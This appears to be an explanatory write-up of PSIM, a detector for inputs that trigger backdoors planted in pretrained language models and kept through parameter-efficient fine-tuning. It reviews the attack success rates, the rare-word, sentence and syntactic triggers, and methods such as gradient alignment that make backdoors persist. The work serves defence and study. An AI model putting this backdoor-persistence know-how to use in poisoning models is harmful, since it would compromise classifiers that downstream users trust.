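# PSIM: detecting triggered inputs to backdoored language models after parameter-efficient fine-tuning

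## Backdoored pretrained models and why light fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

PSIM (Poisoned Sample Identification Module) detects inputs that trigger a hidden backdoor in a text classifier. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for people who build such a classifier on a language model that somebody else trained. Training a language model from scratch costs far more than most users can spend, so they download a pretrained model, which has already learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of text. Before deploying it, they fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled examples of their own task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Even if their own data and code are safe, they are still trusting the downloaded weights, the millions or billions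 of numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a pretrained model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input, and behave normally otherwise. In a classifier, the chosen output is a class, called the target label. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that an attacker can put the backdoor into the weights before the victim downloads them, and that it can still work after the victim fine-tunes the model. They called this weight poisoning. In one example, a classifier gave a hostile film review a 0.10% chance of being positive, and inserting the meaningless token "cf" raised this to 100%. A spammer could use a similar trigger to get any message past a spam filter. An attacker could easily distribute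 the poisoned weights by hosting a copy of a standard model or advertising one as specialised for some field.

### Full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters. For a model with billions of them this takes more memory and computing than many users have, which is why parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) has become common: the user trains a small set of parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Zhao and colleagues tested four PEFT methods. The best known, LoRA, adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix. In the notation of *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024),

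$$W' = W + AB,$$

where $W$ is the fixed $d \times k$ matrix from the download, $A$ has size $d \times r$, $B$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 1{,}024$ and $r = 8$, the rank in the PSIM experiments, the user trains 16,384 numbers in place of 1,048,576.

The other three methods train continuous vectors that the model receives as artificial prompt tokens. Prompt-tuning places a few of these vectors in front of the input. P-tuning v1 produces them with a small trainable encoder, and P-tuning v2 supplies them at every layer, so it trains more parameters. All four methods leave the downloaded weights as the attacker set them.

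### The threat model

The attacker trains the pretrained model on data that contain the trigger, releases it, and later submits triggered inputs (which Zhao and colleagues call poisoned samples) to the deployed classifier. How well the attack works depends partly on what the attacker knows about the victim, and the PSIM experiments cover two cases. Under full task knowledge, the attacker knows the victim's task but has to poison the model with a different dataset. The experiments use IMDB film reviews in place of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment; MR movie reviews in place of CR, a set of product reviews; and SST-2 in place of CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. The last two datasets are not very similar, because sentiment and grammaticality have little in common beyond the number of classes.

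Under full data knowledge, the attacker has the victim's training data and procedure, as might happen when a victim without enough computing power hires the attacker to do the training. Kurita and colleagues use the same phrase for an attacker who has the dataset but does not know the learning rate or optimiser, so the two papers' results for full data knowledge are not directly comparable.

The defender has the poisoned weights and a clean labelled dataset for the real task, but does not know the trigger or the target label. Inspecting this dataset will not help, because it does not contain the trigger.

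Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors with three kinds of trigger:

- **BadNet** inserts a rare word, here "mn".
- **InSent** inserts a fixed sentence, here "I watched this 3D movie".
- **SynAttack** rewrites the whole input into a chosen syntactic structure, for instance a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. No particular word gives it away, and ordinary text may contain the same structure by chance.

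Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy (CA) is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that receive the target label}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}.$$

When a detector screens the inputs, a triggered input that it rejects counts as a failed attack. Several related papers report the same idea as a "label flip rate", which Kurita and colleagues compute only over inputs whose true label differs from the target. An attacker wants both the attack success rate and clean accuracy to be high, since a drop in clean accuracy might make the victim suspicious.

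### What survives clean fine-tuning

The main experiments used BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, with roughly 350 million parameters each, and LLaMA-7B, with seven billion. All three are small by 2026 standards. Zhao and colleagues poisoned each model by full fine-tuning with 800 to 1,500 clean-label samples, which are examples that contain the trigger and whose correct label was already the target. After poisoning, every model had an ASR above 95%. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data by each method, as a victim would, and measured the remaining ASR. They did not run P-tuning v2 on LLaMA. For SST-2 under full task knowledge, the ASR in per cent was as follows:

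| Model and attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 | 99.30 | 98.31 |
| BERT, InSent | 68.24 | 100 | 99.78 | 99.26 | 95.85 |
| BERT, SynAttack | 67.88 | 79.32 | 91.32 | 88.03 | 80.78 |
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 13.75 | 99.74 | 100 | 99.96 | 43.78 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 9.35 | 87.09 | 97.76 | 98.64 | 66.30 |
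| RoBERTa, SynAttack | 58.45 | 71.10 | 80.60 | 72.71 | 66.41 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 33.66 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA, InSent | 14.19 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA, SynAttack | 47.19 | 70.85 | 95.05 | 87.02 | – |

In every row, PEFT preserves more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning. For LLaMA with InSent, ASR is 14.19% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA. The widest gap is for RoBERTa with InSent, where ASR is 9.35% after full fine-tuning and 98.64% after P-tuning v1. Users can't detect the backdoor from clean accuracy, since LLaMA poisoned with BadNet scores 95.94% after LoRA and an unpoisoned model scores 95.99%. Varying the number of prompt vectors or the size of the P-tuning encoder changed ASR little, but changing the learning rate made it fluctuate more.

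The pattern mostly holds on the other datasets. On AG's News, a topic-classification dataset with more than two classes, BERT with BadNet had an ASR of 45.65% after full fine-tuning and over 99% after each PEFT method. In some cases, full fine-tuning left a higher ASR than a PEFT method did, most visibly for BERT with SynAttack on CoLA. Under full task knowledge, ASR there was 23.99% after full fine-tuning and 16.45% after LoRA. Under full data knowledge, it was 85.66% after full fine-tuning and 73.51% after prompt-tuning.

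Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. When the attacker had only a proxy dataset, BERT with BadNet still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 77.63% after full fine-tuning. The ASR was 99.67% for LLaMA with InSent under full data knowledge, where the attacker has the victim's own data, and 98.57% for Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, with BadNet on SST-2. Attacks generally succeed more often under full data knowledge, as one would expect when the victim's fine-tuning brings no shift in the data. For LLaMA with LoRA, the average ASR rises from 90.28% to 99.52%. BERT with BadNet is an exception, with an ASR of 45.80% after full fine-tuning in that setting, well below the figure for a proxy dataset.

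The CoLA results look even worse. With the word and sentence triggers, ASR after full fine-tuning was between 98.33% and 100% on all three main models under full task knowledge. Some of this may have nothing to do with a backdoor. The target label is 0, which marks an unacceptable sentence in CoLA, and inserting "mn" into a grammatical sentence makes it unacceptable, so a classifier without a backdoor might well predict 0 too. Zhao and colleagues don't report the ASR of an unpoisoned model, which is needed to separate the two effects. This is less of a concern on SST-2, at least for rare words, because Kurita and colleagues measured a label flip rate of 4.2% for an unpoisoned BERT.

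### Catastrophic forgetting

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Full fine-tuning changes the parameters that store the association between trigger and target label, so it can overwrite that association. PEFT changes few parameters or only adds new ones, so the association remains.

Kurita and colleagues give the mathematics for the full fine-tuning case. Let $\mathcal{L}_P$ be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works, and $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ the victim's loss on the clean task. After one fine-tuning step with learning rate $\eta$, the backdoor's loss changes by approximately

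$$-\eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are nearly orthogonal, the backdoor's loss barely changes. A rare trigger word helps the attacker because it seldom or never appears in the victim's data, so fine-tuning hardly changes its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model.

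The gradients may not conflict, which partly explains why full fine-tuning is unreliable at removing backdoors. When Kurita and colleagues fully fine-tuned a BERT model on SST-2, a plain backdoor planted with IMDB data kept 14.5% of its effect, while one planted with Yelp or Amazon reviews kept 100%. An attacker can also reduce the conflict by adding a penalty for conflicting gradients during poisoning, which raised the 14.5% to 99.8%. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that clean fine-tuning of small Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3.2 models cut plain rare-token backdoors from 100% to 70%, from 46% to 0 and from 87% to 4%, while backdoors with triggers optimised to align the gradients stayed at 100%.

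For PEFT the forgetting account is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues point to P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters than P-tuning v1 and forgets more of the backdoor, with an average ASR on RoBERTa of 58.83%, against 90.43% for v1. On BERT with BadNet, however, the two methods differ by about one percentage point. Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that backdoors survive LoRA mainly because its updates are small and poorly directed, rather than because they are low-rank. In their tests on BERT with SST-2, three LoRA variants (PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA) left between 35% and 56% of the BadNet backdoor, less than full fine-tuning did, but practically all of the InSent backdoor. Their figures for plain LoRA and full fine-tuning are nearly identical to those of Zhao and colleagues, so they do not count as an independent replication.

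### Backdoors in the added parameters, and backdoors built for PEFT

A year before the PSIM paper, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* that training only a few parameters makes a backdoor easier to lose. This doesn't contradict the PSIM paper, because the backdoor is in different parameters in the two settings. In Gu and Fu's setting, the base model is clean and frozen, and the attacker poisons a small PEFT module that the user downloads and then retrains, so retraining updates the parameters that carry the backdoor. In the setting of Zhao and colleagues, the backdoor is in the base weights, which PEFT doesn't change.

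Even in the setting of Gu and colleagues, retraining only partly removed the backdoor. With BERT as the base model, a plain backdoor still worked on 64.5% to 87.1% of triggered inputs in sentiment tasks after retraining, and on 10.3% to 87.5% in spam detection, where it weakened most when the user's dataset was much larger than the attacker's. Their attack, which adjusts the gradients during poisoning, raised the sentiment range to 73.7–99.4%. Poisoned modules have since become a more practical concern because public hubs now host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), and many users deploy them after at most a quick check.

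*PETA* (Hong and Wang, 2023) comes closer to the PSIM setting. The attacker poisons the base weights, and the user adds new PEFT parameters and trains them on clean data. Unlike in the earlier work, the attacker simulates the user's training in advance. The attacker alternates between training a stand-in set of PEFT parameters on clean data and adjusting the base weights so that the backdoor still works with those parameters attached, then discards the stand-in parameters and releases the base model. On RoBERTa-base, with LoRA or adapters (small trainable modules inserted between the model's layers), the backdoor flipped the model's prediction on 87.24% to 99.91% of triggered inputs when the attacker knew the user's dataset and PEFT method.

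The baseline in that experiment is more useful than the attack for judging the PSIM paper. Hong and Wang also poisoned the base weights in the ordinary way, with no rehearsal, and 81.58% to 99.77% of triggered inputs still received the target label after PEFT. This independently supports the claim that ordinary weight poisoning survives PEFT, on different datasets and with a trigger based on writing style. They did not compare PEFT with full fine-tuning, so the evidence that PEFT is the more dangerous choice still comes mainly from Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

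After PEFT, the poisoned models still assigned the target label to triggered inputs with high confidence (the probability a classifier gives to its most likely class). PSIM uses this to detect triggered inputs. It trains a second copy of the poisoned model on random labels, which greatly lowers its confidence on ordinary inputs but leaves its response to the trigger largely intact.

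## How to train the PSIM detector and filter inputs with it

A defender who uses PSIM builds two classifiers from the same download. The victim model does the real task, and the detector decides which inputs reach it. Zhao and colleagues train the two separately, so training the detector can't change the victim model's parameters. The procedure is:

1. Copy the poisoned model.
2. Copy the clean training set and replace every label with a random one, leaving the texts as they are.
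3. Train the copied model on the random labels with a PEFT method (P-tuning v1 in the main experiments). The result is the detector.
4. Train the victim model on the original training set, with the true labels, by PEFT or full fine-tuning.
5. Run each incoming input through the detector first. If the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold γ, reject the input.
6. Otherwise pass the input to the victim model and return its prediction.

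The paper's introduction describes the detector as a victim model that is trained further, but in the method section and the algorithm, the detector's training starts from the poisoned weights, before any training on the real task.

The training objective for the detector is

$$\theta_{\text{PSIM}} = \arg\min \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_r)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta_p),\,y_r\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a clean training text, $y_r$ its random label, $\theta_p$ the poisoned weights, $f$ the model as the PEFT method adapts it, and $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss. Under PEFT, the minimisation changes only the small set of trainable parameters. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the trained detector gives to class $c$, the filter is

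$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } \max_c p_c(x) > \gamma, \\ \text{victim model's prediction} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule uses the size of the largest probability and ignores which class it belongs to, so the defender does not need to know the target label.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned with the Adam optimiser, using batches of 8 or 32 texts and learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.002 depending on the method. The prompt-based methods used four or five artificial prompt tokens, and the encoder had a hidden size of 64 or 128. They ran all of this on a GPU with 48 GB of memory.

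### Why random labels lower confidence on clean inputs

Suppose the task has $L$ classes and the defender draws every label uniformly, without regard to the text. For a given text, each class is then equally likely to be the label, and the expected cross-entropy loss is

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L} \log p_c.$$

The expected loss is lowest when every $p_c$ equals $1/L$. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a detector that assigns 50% to each class and 1.52 for one that assigns 95% to either class. Training therefore pushes confidence on clean inputs towards 50% in a two-class task and 25% in a four-class task.

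Uniform labels are a special case. If the random label is class $c$ with probability $q_c$, still independently of the text, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_c q_c \log p_c = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term, the entropy of the labels, is fixed. The second term measures how far the detector's probabilities are from the label frequencies, and is zero only when they match. So the detector learns the label frequencies, whatever they are.

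The defender could also randomise the labels by shuffling the existing ones among the texts. Shuffling preserves each class's share of the data, so confidence on clean inputs would settle near the share of the largest class. That share is about 50% in a balanced two-class dataset, but roughly 70% of the sentences in CoLA are labelled "acceptable", which would put ordinary clean inputs right at a threshold of 0.7.

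Zhao and colleagues write that they "randomly reset" the labels, which could mean either drawing them uniformly or shuffling the existing ones. On CoLA, their detector lowered clean accuracy by less than four points in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, attack and attacker knowledge, so its confidence on clean inputs must usually have stayed below the threshold. Either uniform labels or shuffled labels with a threshold of 0.75 could produce this result. A defender should draw labels uniformly, because the usual thresholds are set for a confidence near $1/L$ on clean inputs.

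Deliberately wrong labels are a worse choice for PSIM, although two related methods use them. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi et al., 2023), a detector for backdoored image classifiers, moves every label to the next class, and *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang et al., 2022), a method for removing backdoors, draws a random incorrect class. With only two classes, both procedures swap the labels. The copied model could then learn the reversed task and be highly confident on clean inputs, so PSIM would reject most of them. *BaDExpert* avoids this problem because its rule uses the retrained model's confidence in the class that the original model predicts, which for a clean input is normally the class the retrained model has learned not to predict.

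One weakness of the derivation is that it averages over many possible draws of the labels, whereas the PSIM algorithm assigns them once, before training. A large model trained for long enough could memorise each text's random label, and its confidence could rise again. Zhu and colleagues draw new labels for every pass through the data, so there are no fixed labels to memorise. Small PEFT modules and short training probably also limit memorisation, though Zhao and colleagues don't measure it.

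### Whether the link to the target label survives

The detector must also stay confident on triggered inputs. Zhao and colleagues argue that it will because triggers are rare. None of the training texts contains the trigger, so the random labels never directly contradict the trigger's association with the target label. This argument is weaker for a syntactic trigger, since ordinary training sentences may have the same structure.

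Rarity alone does not guarantee that the backdoor survives. Clean and triggered inputs pass through the same network, so training that disrupts the classification of clean inputs could disrupt the backdoor as well. Xie and colleagues provide the best independent evidence that it need not. They fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on a small set of mislabelled clean images, with a low learning rate (0.0001 by default). Accuracy on clean images collapsed, but the attack success rate stayed high. The pattern held across a range of attacks, datasets and architectures.

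Zhu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They retrained backdoored models on randomly labelled clean data to make them forget both the real task and the backdoor, then restored the real task with a small set of correctly labelled data. The backdoor did not return in either image or language models. Using an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights, they also concluded that random labelling makes a model forget an unknown backdoor as much as training on a fixed clean dataset can.

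The strength of the training may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues stress that their training is gentle, while Zhu and colleagues want a large loss that substantially changes the layers near the output. PSIM with PEFT is closer to gentle training because the poisoned weights stay fixed, but the trained vectors still change how the network processes every input.

If the link breaks, the detector gives triggered inputs about the same low confidence as clean ones and lets them through to a victim model whose backdoor still works. The defender has no triggered inputs and so cannot check for this failure. A sensible precaution is to hold out some clean texts and stop training the detector once its confidence on them settles near $1/L$, since further training has no benefit and could weaken the backdoor signal. Zhao and colleagues did not test this stopping rule.

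### Worked examples

In this example, a film-review classifier has a backdoor that makes it answer "negative" whenever the word "mn" appears, and γ is 0.7. The probabilities below are invented.

| Input | Detector: positive | Detector: negative | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean review A | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Victim model classifies it |
| Review A with "mn" inserted | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Rejected |
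| Clean review B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | Rejected by mistake |
| Review C with "mn" inserted | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Reaches the victim model |

The detector's leaning towards "positive" on review A is meaningless because the detector can no longer do the task. The victim model supplies the actual answer. Review B is a false alarm, so the user loses a correct classification. Review C is a successful attack if the victim model then outputs "negative".

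A task with more classes needs a lower threshold. Zhao and colleagues note that clean confidence falls below 50% when there are more than two classes, but they describe no adjustment of the threshold for the four-class AG's News. Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, a later defence for PEFT, used PSIM as a baseline and rescaled its threshold to

$$\gamma_L = \frac{2\gamma}{L}.$$

With γ = 0.7, the threshold is 1.4 times the confidence of a uniform guess for any number of classes. With four classes, it is 0.35.

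Suppose the detector gives a clean news item probabilities of 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21 for world news, sport, business and technology. Its confidence is the highest of these, 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.35, so PSIM passes the item to the victim model. If the detector gives a triggered item probabilities of 0.52, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.14, its confidence of 0.52 exceeds the threshold and PSIM rejects the item. The item would have passed at the unscaled threshold of 0.7, even though 0.52 is about twice the 0.25 that a uniform guess would give each class.

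The rescaled threshold leaves less room for error on clean inputs as the number of classes grows. It is 20 percentage points above a uniform guess with two classes, 10 points above with four, and 2 points above with twenty. A defender with many classes should check how many clean inputs exceed the threshold before relying on it.

### Choosing the threshold

Zhao and colleagues compared values of 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 for the threshold γ on a P-tuning v1 model. All five helped detect triggered inputs, and 0.7 gave the best overall result. In the main experiments they set γ by hand to 0.7 or 0.75, depending on the model. They list the lack of a better way to choose γ as a limitation.

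They also report that overly large thresholds tend to hurt clean accuracy, which is inconsistent with their rejection rule. For a fixed detector, every input rejected at a threshold of 0.8 is also rejected at 0.7, so raising the threshold cannot increase the number of rejections. A high threshold should therefore protect clean accuracy and let more attacks succeed. In the invented film-review example, a threshold of 0.75 would let clean review B through, while a threshold of 0.6 would catch triggered review C.

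Clean accuracy seems to count each rejected input as an error. When Zhao and colleagues applied a P-tuning v1 detector to five BERT victim models, clean accuracy fell by 1.97 or 1.98 percentage points for each, which makes sense if the detector rejects the same clean inputs every time and each rejection counts as an error. The statement could be true if clean accuracy counted only the inputs that pass the filter, since the extra inputs admitted by a higher threshold might be harder to classify. If rejections do count as errors, the statement may have the direction reversed, or something besides the threshold may have varied between the runs.

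Consistent with the rule, Kim and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.52, 0.55, 0.6, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.7, and chose the smallest that lowered the victim model's clean accuracy on validation data by no more than 2%. If none qualified, they kept 0.7. They needed lower values because 0.7 was mostly ineffective against the backdoors they studied, which an attacker plants without targeting a particular task.

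A defender can use clean validation data to choose the lowest threshold that keeps the loss of clean accuracy acceptable, but can't tell from these data how many attacks it will stop. This is more realistic than looking for the best balance between clean accuracy and attack success, which was found at 0.7, because that search requires triggered inputs that a real defender doesn't have.

### Choosing how to train the detector

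PSIM's design does not depend on any one PEFT method, or on PEFT at all. Zhao and colleagues trained five detectors on BERT poisoned with BadNet, using SST-2 under full task knowledge, and applied each to victim models fine-tuned in different ways. For a victim model fine-tuned with LoRA, the results in per cent were:

| How the detector was trained | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
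| No detector | 92.00 | 99.70 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.63 | 3.63 |
| LoRA | 90.04 | 15.40 |
| Prompt-tuning | 89.58 | 7.88 |
| P-tuning v1 | 90.02 | 7.92 |
| P-tuning v2 | 87.99 | 27.79 |

The detector trained by full fine-tuning stops the most attacks, so detection does not require PEFT. P-tuning v1 has about 1.4 percentage points higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning and takes less memory to train. Prompt-tuning does almost as well as P-tuning v1. LoRA matches P-tuning v1 on clean accuracy but lets through about twice as many attacks, and P-tuning v2 is worst on both measures. Zhao and colleagues call the differences slight, which seems to understate them, since the attack success rate with P-tuning v2 is more than seven times the rate with full fine-tuning.

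The number of trained parameters does not explain this ordering. If training more parameters simply erased more of the backdoor, full fine-tuning would produce the worst detector, and it does not. The methods also used different learning rates, which could matter as much as the choice of method, given Xie and colleagues' emphasis on gentle training. The table covers only one model, one dataset and one attack, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking.

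This case also favours full fine-tuning. In the same setting, full fine-tuning on the true labels left most of this BERT backdoor working but removed most of the InSent backdoor from LLaMA. A fully fine-tuned detector might lose the backdoor signal in a model like LLaMA, and Zhao and colleagues did not run the comparison there.

Training the detector with PEFT also saves storage. A fully fine-tuned detector is a second complete model, but if the victim model and the detector both use PEFT, they can share one copy of the fixed downloaded weights and store only their own small sets of trained parameters. Each accepted input still needs two predictions, one from the detector and one from the victim model. Kim and colleagues object to this extra computation and to the need for a separate detector for each task, which reduces the convenience that leads people to use PEFT.

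## How to judge whether the detector works, and where it fails

Most of the evidence that PSIM works comes from Zhao and colleagues' own evaluation, published in June 2024, which used the small models already described. They designed the detector, planted the backdoors and chose the competing defences.

### Results against three defences that edit the input

PSIM decides whether to pass each input to the victim model, without editing the text. The three defences in the main comparison edit the text and then pass every input to the model.

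ONION deletes words that make a text read unnaturally. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, gave each word the suspicion score

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i,$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text, a measure of how improbable the language model GPT-2 finds it, and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$. Deleting a meaningless "mn" from a film review lowers the perplexity sharply, so "mn" gets a high score. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the defender tunes on validation data.

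Back-translation translates the text into German and back into English, which may remove the trigger. SCPD paraphrases the text into a fixed syntactic structure, which should replace a syntactic trigger. Zhao and colleagues took both methods from *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the SynAttack trigger.

The table gives results for LoRA victim models on SST-2 in the full task knowledge setting, where the attacker had only a proxy dataset. Each cell lists the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

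| Model and attack | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | SCPD | PSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | 99.70 / 92.00 | 20.68 / 90.49 | 22.00 / 89.56 | 39.82 / 81.54 | 7.92 / 90.02 |
| BERT, InSent | 100 / 92.49 | 93.50 / 90.88 | 93.50 / 89.78 | 32.34 / 81.60 | 17.82 / 86.34 |
| BERT, SynAttack | 79.32 / 92.31 | 76.89 / 90.49 | 76.78 / 90.88 | 39.71 / 81.32 | 33.03 / 86.87 |
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 99.74 / 95.71 | 18.81 / 93.95 | 19.36 / 93.02 | 38.17 / 85.33 | 0 / 95.66 |
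| RoBERTa, InSent | 87.09 / 95.68 | 78.43 / 93.90 | 60.83 / 93.79 | 26.84 / 84.18 | 0.14 / 95.62 |
| RoBERTa, SynAttack | 71.10 / 95.79 | 67.98 / 93.90 | 58.63 / 92.80 | 37.95 / 83.96 | 7.40 / 95.13 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 100 / 95.94 | 21.45 / 90.71 | 20.79 / 91.98 | 40.37 / 84.56 | 0 / 94.78 |
| LLaMA, InSent | 100 / 96.10 | 93.83 / 91.21 | 94.38 / 93.68 | 27.72 / 84.78 | 0 / 94.51 |
| LLaMA, SynAttack | 70.85 / 95.61 | 69.30 / 91.43 | 57.53 / 92.42 | 44.33 / 85.22 | 29.04 / 94.07 |

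PSIM gives the lowest attack success rate in every row. It also preserves the most clean accuracy of the four defences on RoBERTa and LLaMA, but on BERT it preserves less than ONION. SCPD lowers clean accuracy by 10 to 12 points throughout, because its paraphrasing often changes the text's meaning.

ONION works reasonably well against rare-word triggers but badly against fixed sentences such as "I watched this 3D movie". That sentence is fluent English, and as *RAP* (2021) explains, a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity of the text around it. PSIM doesn't depend on how fluent the text is, so it can stop every InSent attack on LLaMA, while ONION stops about 6%.

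Zhao and colleagues ran several smaller tests without LLaMA. On AG's News, the four-class topic dataset, they used BERT under full data knowledge. For LoRA victims, PSIM cut the ASR from 99.47% to 7.04% for BadNet, from 99.83% to 8.95% for InSent and from 99.16% to 7.93% for SynAttack, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. On SST-2 with BadNet, PSIM cut the ASR from 100% to 5.39% for Vicuna-7B and to 2.09% for MPT-7B.

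They also planted a word trigger and a sentence trigger in the same BERT model. PSIM reduced the LoRA victim's ASR from 100% to 4.95%, which is better than the 17.82% for the sentence trigger alone. This is odd if each test input contained only one trigger. If each contained both, the detector needed to recognise only the easier one. It is unclear from the description of the test which was the case.

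Finally, Zhao and colleagues attached PSIM to a BERT model with no backdoor, to measure how much accuracy a user would lose if the downloaded model was safe. Clean accuracy fell by 0.14 to 1.08 points, depending on how they had fine-tuned the classifier. They highlight the 0.14, but the loss was 0.86 points for LoRA and 1.08 for P-tuning v1.

### The weak results

PSIM does worst against syntactic triggers on LLaMA. On SST-2, 50.61% to 56.00% of these attacks still succeed under full data knowledge, where the attacker has the victim's own data. On CR, a dataset of product reviews, 53.85% to 60.71% succeed even under full task knowledge. When the victim model is fine-tuned with LoRA on CR, the attack success rate is 41.99% with SCPD and 59.46% with PSIM, but clean accuracy is only 80.77% with SCPD, compared with 93.03% with PSIM.

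These two failures probably have different causes. On CR, PSIM lowers clean accuracy by only 0.26 points, so the detector rejects very few clean inputs. A lower threshold γ might catch many more attacks there without rejecting too many clean inputs. On SST-2, PSIM lowers the LoRA victim's clean accuracy by 4.89 points and still lets 55.34% of attacks through. That detector's confidence scores on clean and triggered inputs must overlap heavily, so moving the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

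Syntactic triggers don't defeat PSIM on every model or dataset. For RoBERTa with LoRA on SST-2 under full data knowledge, PSIM cuts SynAttack's attack success rate (ASR) from 97.91% to 3.30%. In the same setting, it stops all SynAttack inputs to LLaMA on CoLA, the grammar dataset. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why PSIM does so badly with LLaMA on the other two datasets.

PSIM is also weak on BERT with the sentence trigger. On SST-2 under full task knowledge, it lowers clean accuracy by about six points and leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 17.82% for the LoRA victim. Under full data knowledge, the accuracy loss is only 1.43 points, but the ASR is 38.17%. On CoLA under full task knowledge, PSIM stops nearly all the attacks but lowers clean accuracy from 80.66% to 71.03%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' statement that PSIM filters triggered inputs without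 compromising clean accuracy.

The other CoLA results are mostly strong. Under full data knowledge, PSIM reduces the ASR for RoBERTa with LoRA to 0 on BadNet and InSent and to 0.14% on SynAttack. The CoLA results also help show whether "mn" acts as a trigger or only as a grammatical error. Under full task knowledge, the detector starts from weights that the attacker poisoned with film reviews and then trains on random labels, so it never learns to judge grammar. It still stops every BadNet attack on BERT, and the LoRA victim's clean accuracy falls by only 1.37 points. The detector's high confidence on triggered inputs therefore probably comes from a real backdoor, even if grammar explains some of the victim model's answers.

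### What the two metrics leave out

The table does not compare PSIM with the other defences on equal terms. ONION, back-translation and SCPD always return an answer, and the attack counts as a success whenever that answer is the target label, even if the victim model made an ordinary mistake. PSIM can refuse to answer, and each refusal of a triggered input counts as a failed attack.

Qi and colleagues' analysis of ONION indicates roughly how large this effect is. In a test with BadNet on SST-2, ONION removed the trigger and nothing else from 330 triggered sentences, so the backdoored BERT model received the original sentences. It still gave 14.85% of them the target label. Much of the roughly 20% ASR that ONION leaves for BadNet in Zhao and colleagues' table may therefore be ordinary error. The bias is in the opposite direction on clean inputs, where each PSIM refusal seems to count as an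 error.

The ASR after filtering also depends on how often the victim model gives the target label to the triggered inputs that reach it. For LLaMA with SynAttack on SST-2 under full task knowledge, PSIM lowers the ASR from 47.19% to 19.58% with full fine-tuning, from 70.85% to 29.04% with LoRA, and from 95.05% to 50.17% with prompt-tuning. The detector is probably the same in all three cases, but the victim models differ in how much of the backdoor they kept. The 50.17% for prompt-tuning is the best guide to what share of triggered inputs the detector misses, because that victim model gives nearly all of them the target label.

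Clean accuracy also suggests that the victim models share a detector. For BERT with InSent on SST-2, PSIM lowers the clean accuracy of all five victim models by 6.08 to 6.17 points, and the losses are also nearly equal with BadNet. Five good results in one row of the original tables are therefore closer to one successful test of a detector than to five.

The test sets are fairly small. SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences, so a loss of 1.98 points is about 36 sentences. The reported ASRs fit a set of 909 triggered sentences, which is the number of positive reviews in the test set. If none of 909 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

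An attacker can also try more than once. At an ASR of 7.92%, an attacker who sends ten differently worded messages has a 56% chance of getting at least one through, if the detector's misses are independent. They may not be, since the detector could consistently miss some triggers or topics more often than others.

*RAP* compares detectors more informatively by fixing the share of clean inputs that each one wrongly rejects and comparing the share of triggered inputs that each one misses. Zhao and colleagues report neither share directly. The drop in clean accuracy gives only a lower limit on wrongful rejections, because rejecting a clean input that the victim model would have misclassified doesn't change the accuracy.

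### A worked example with rare attacks

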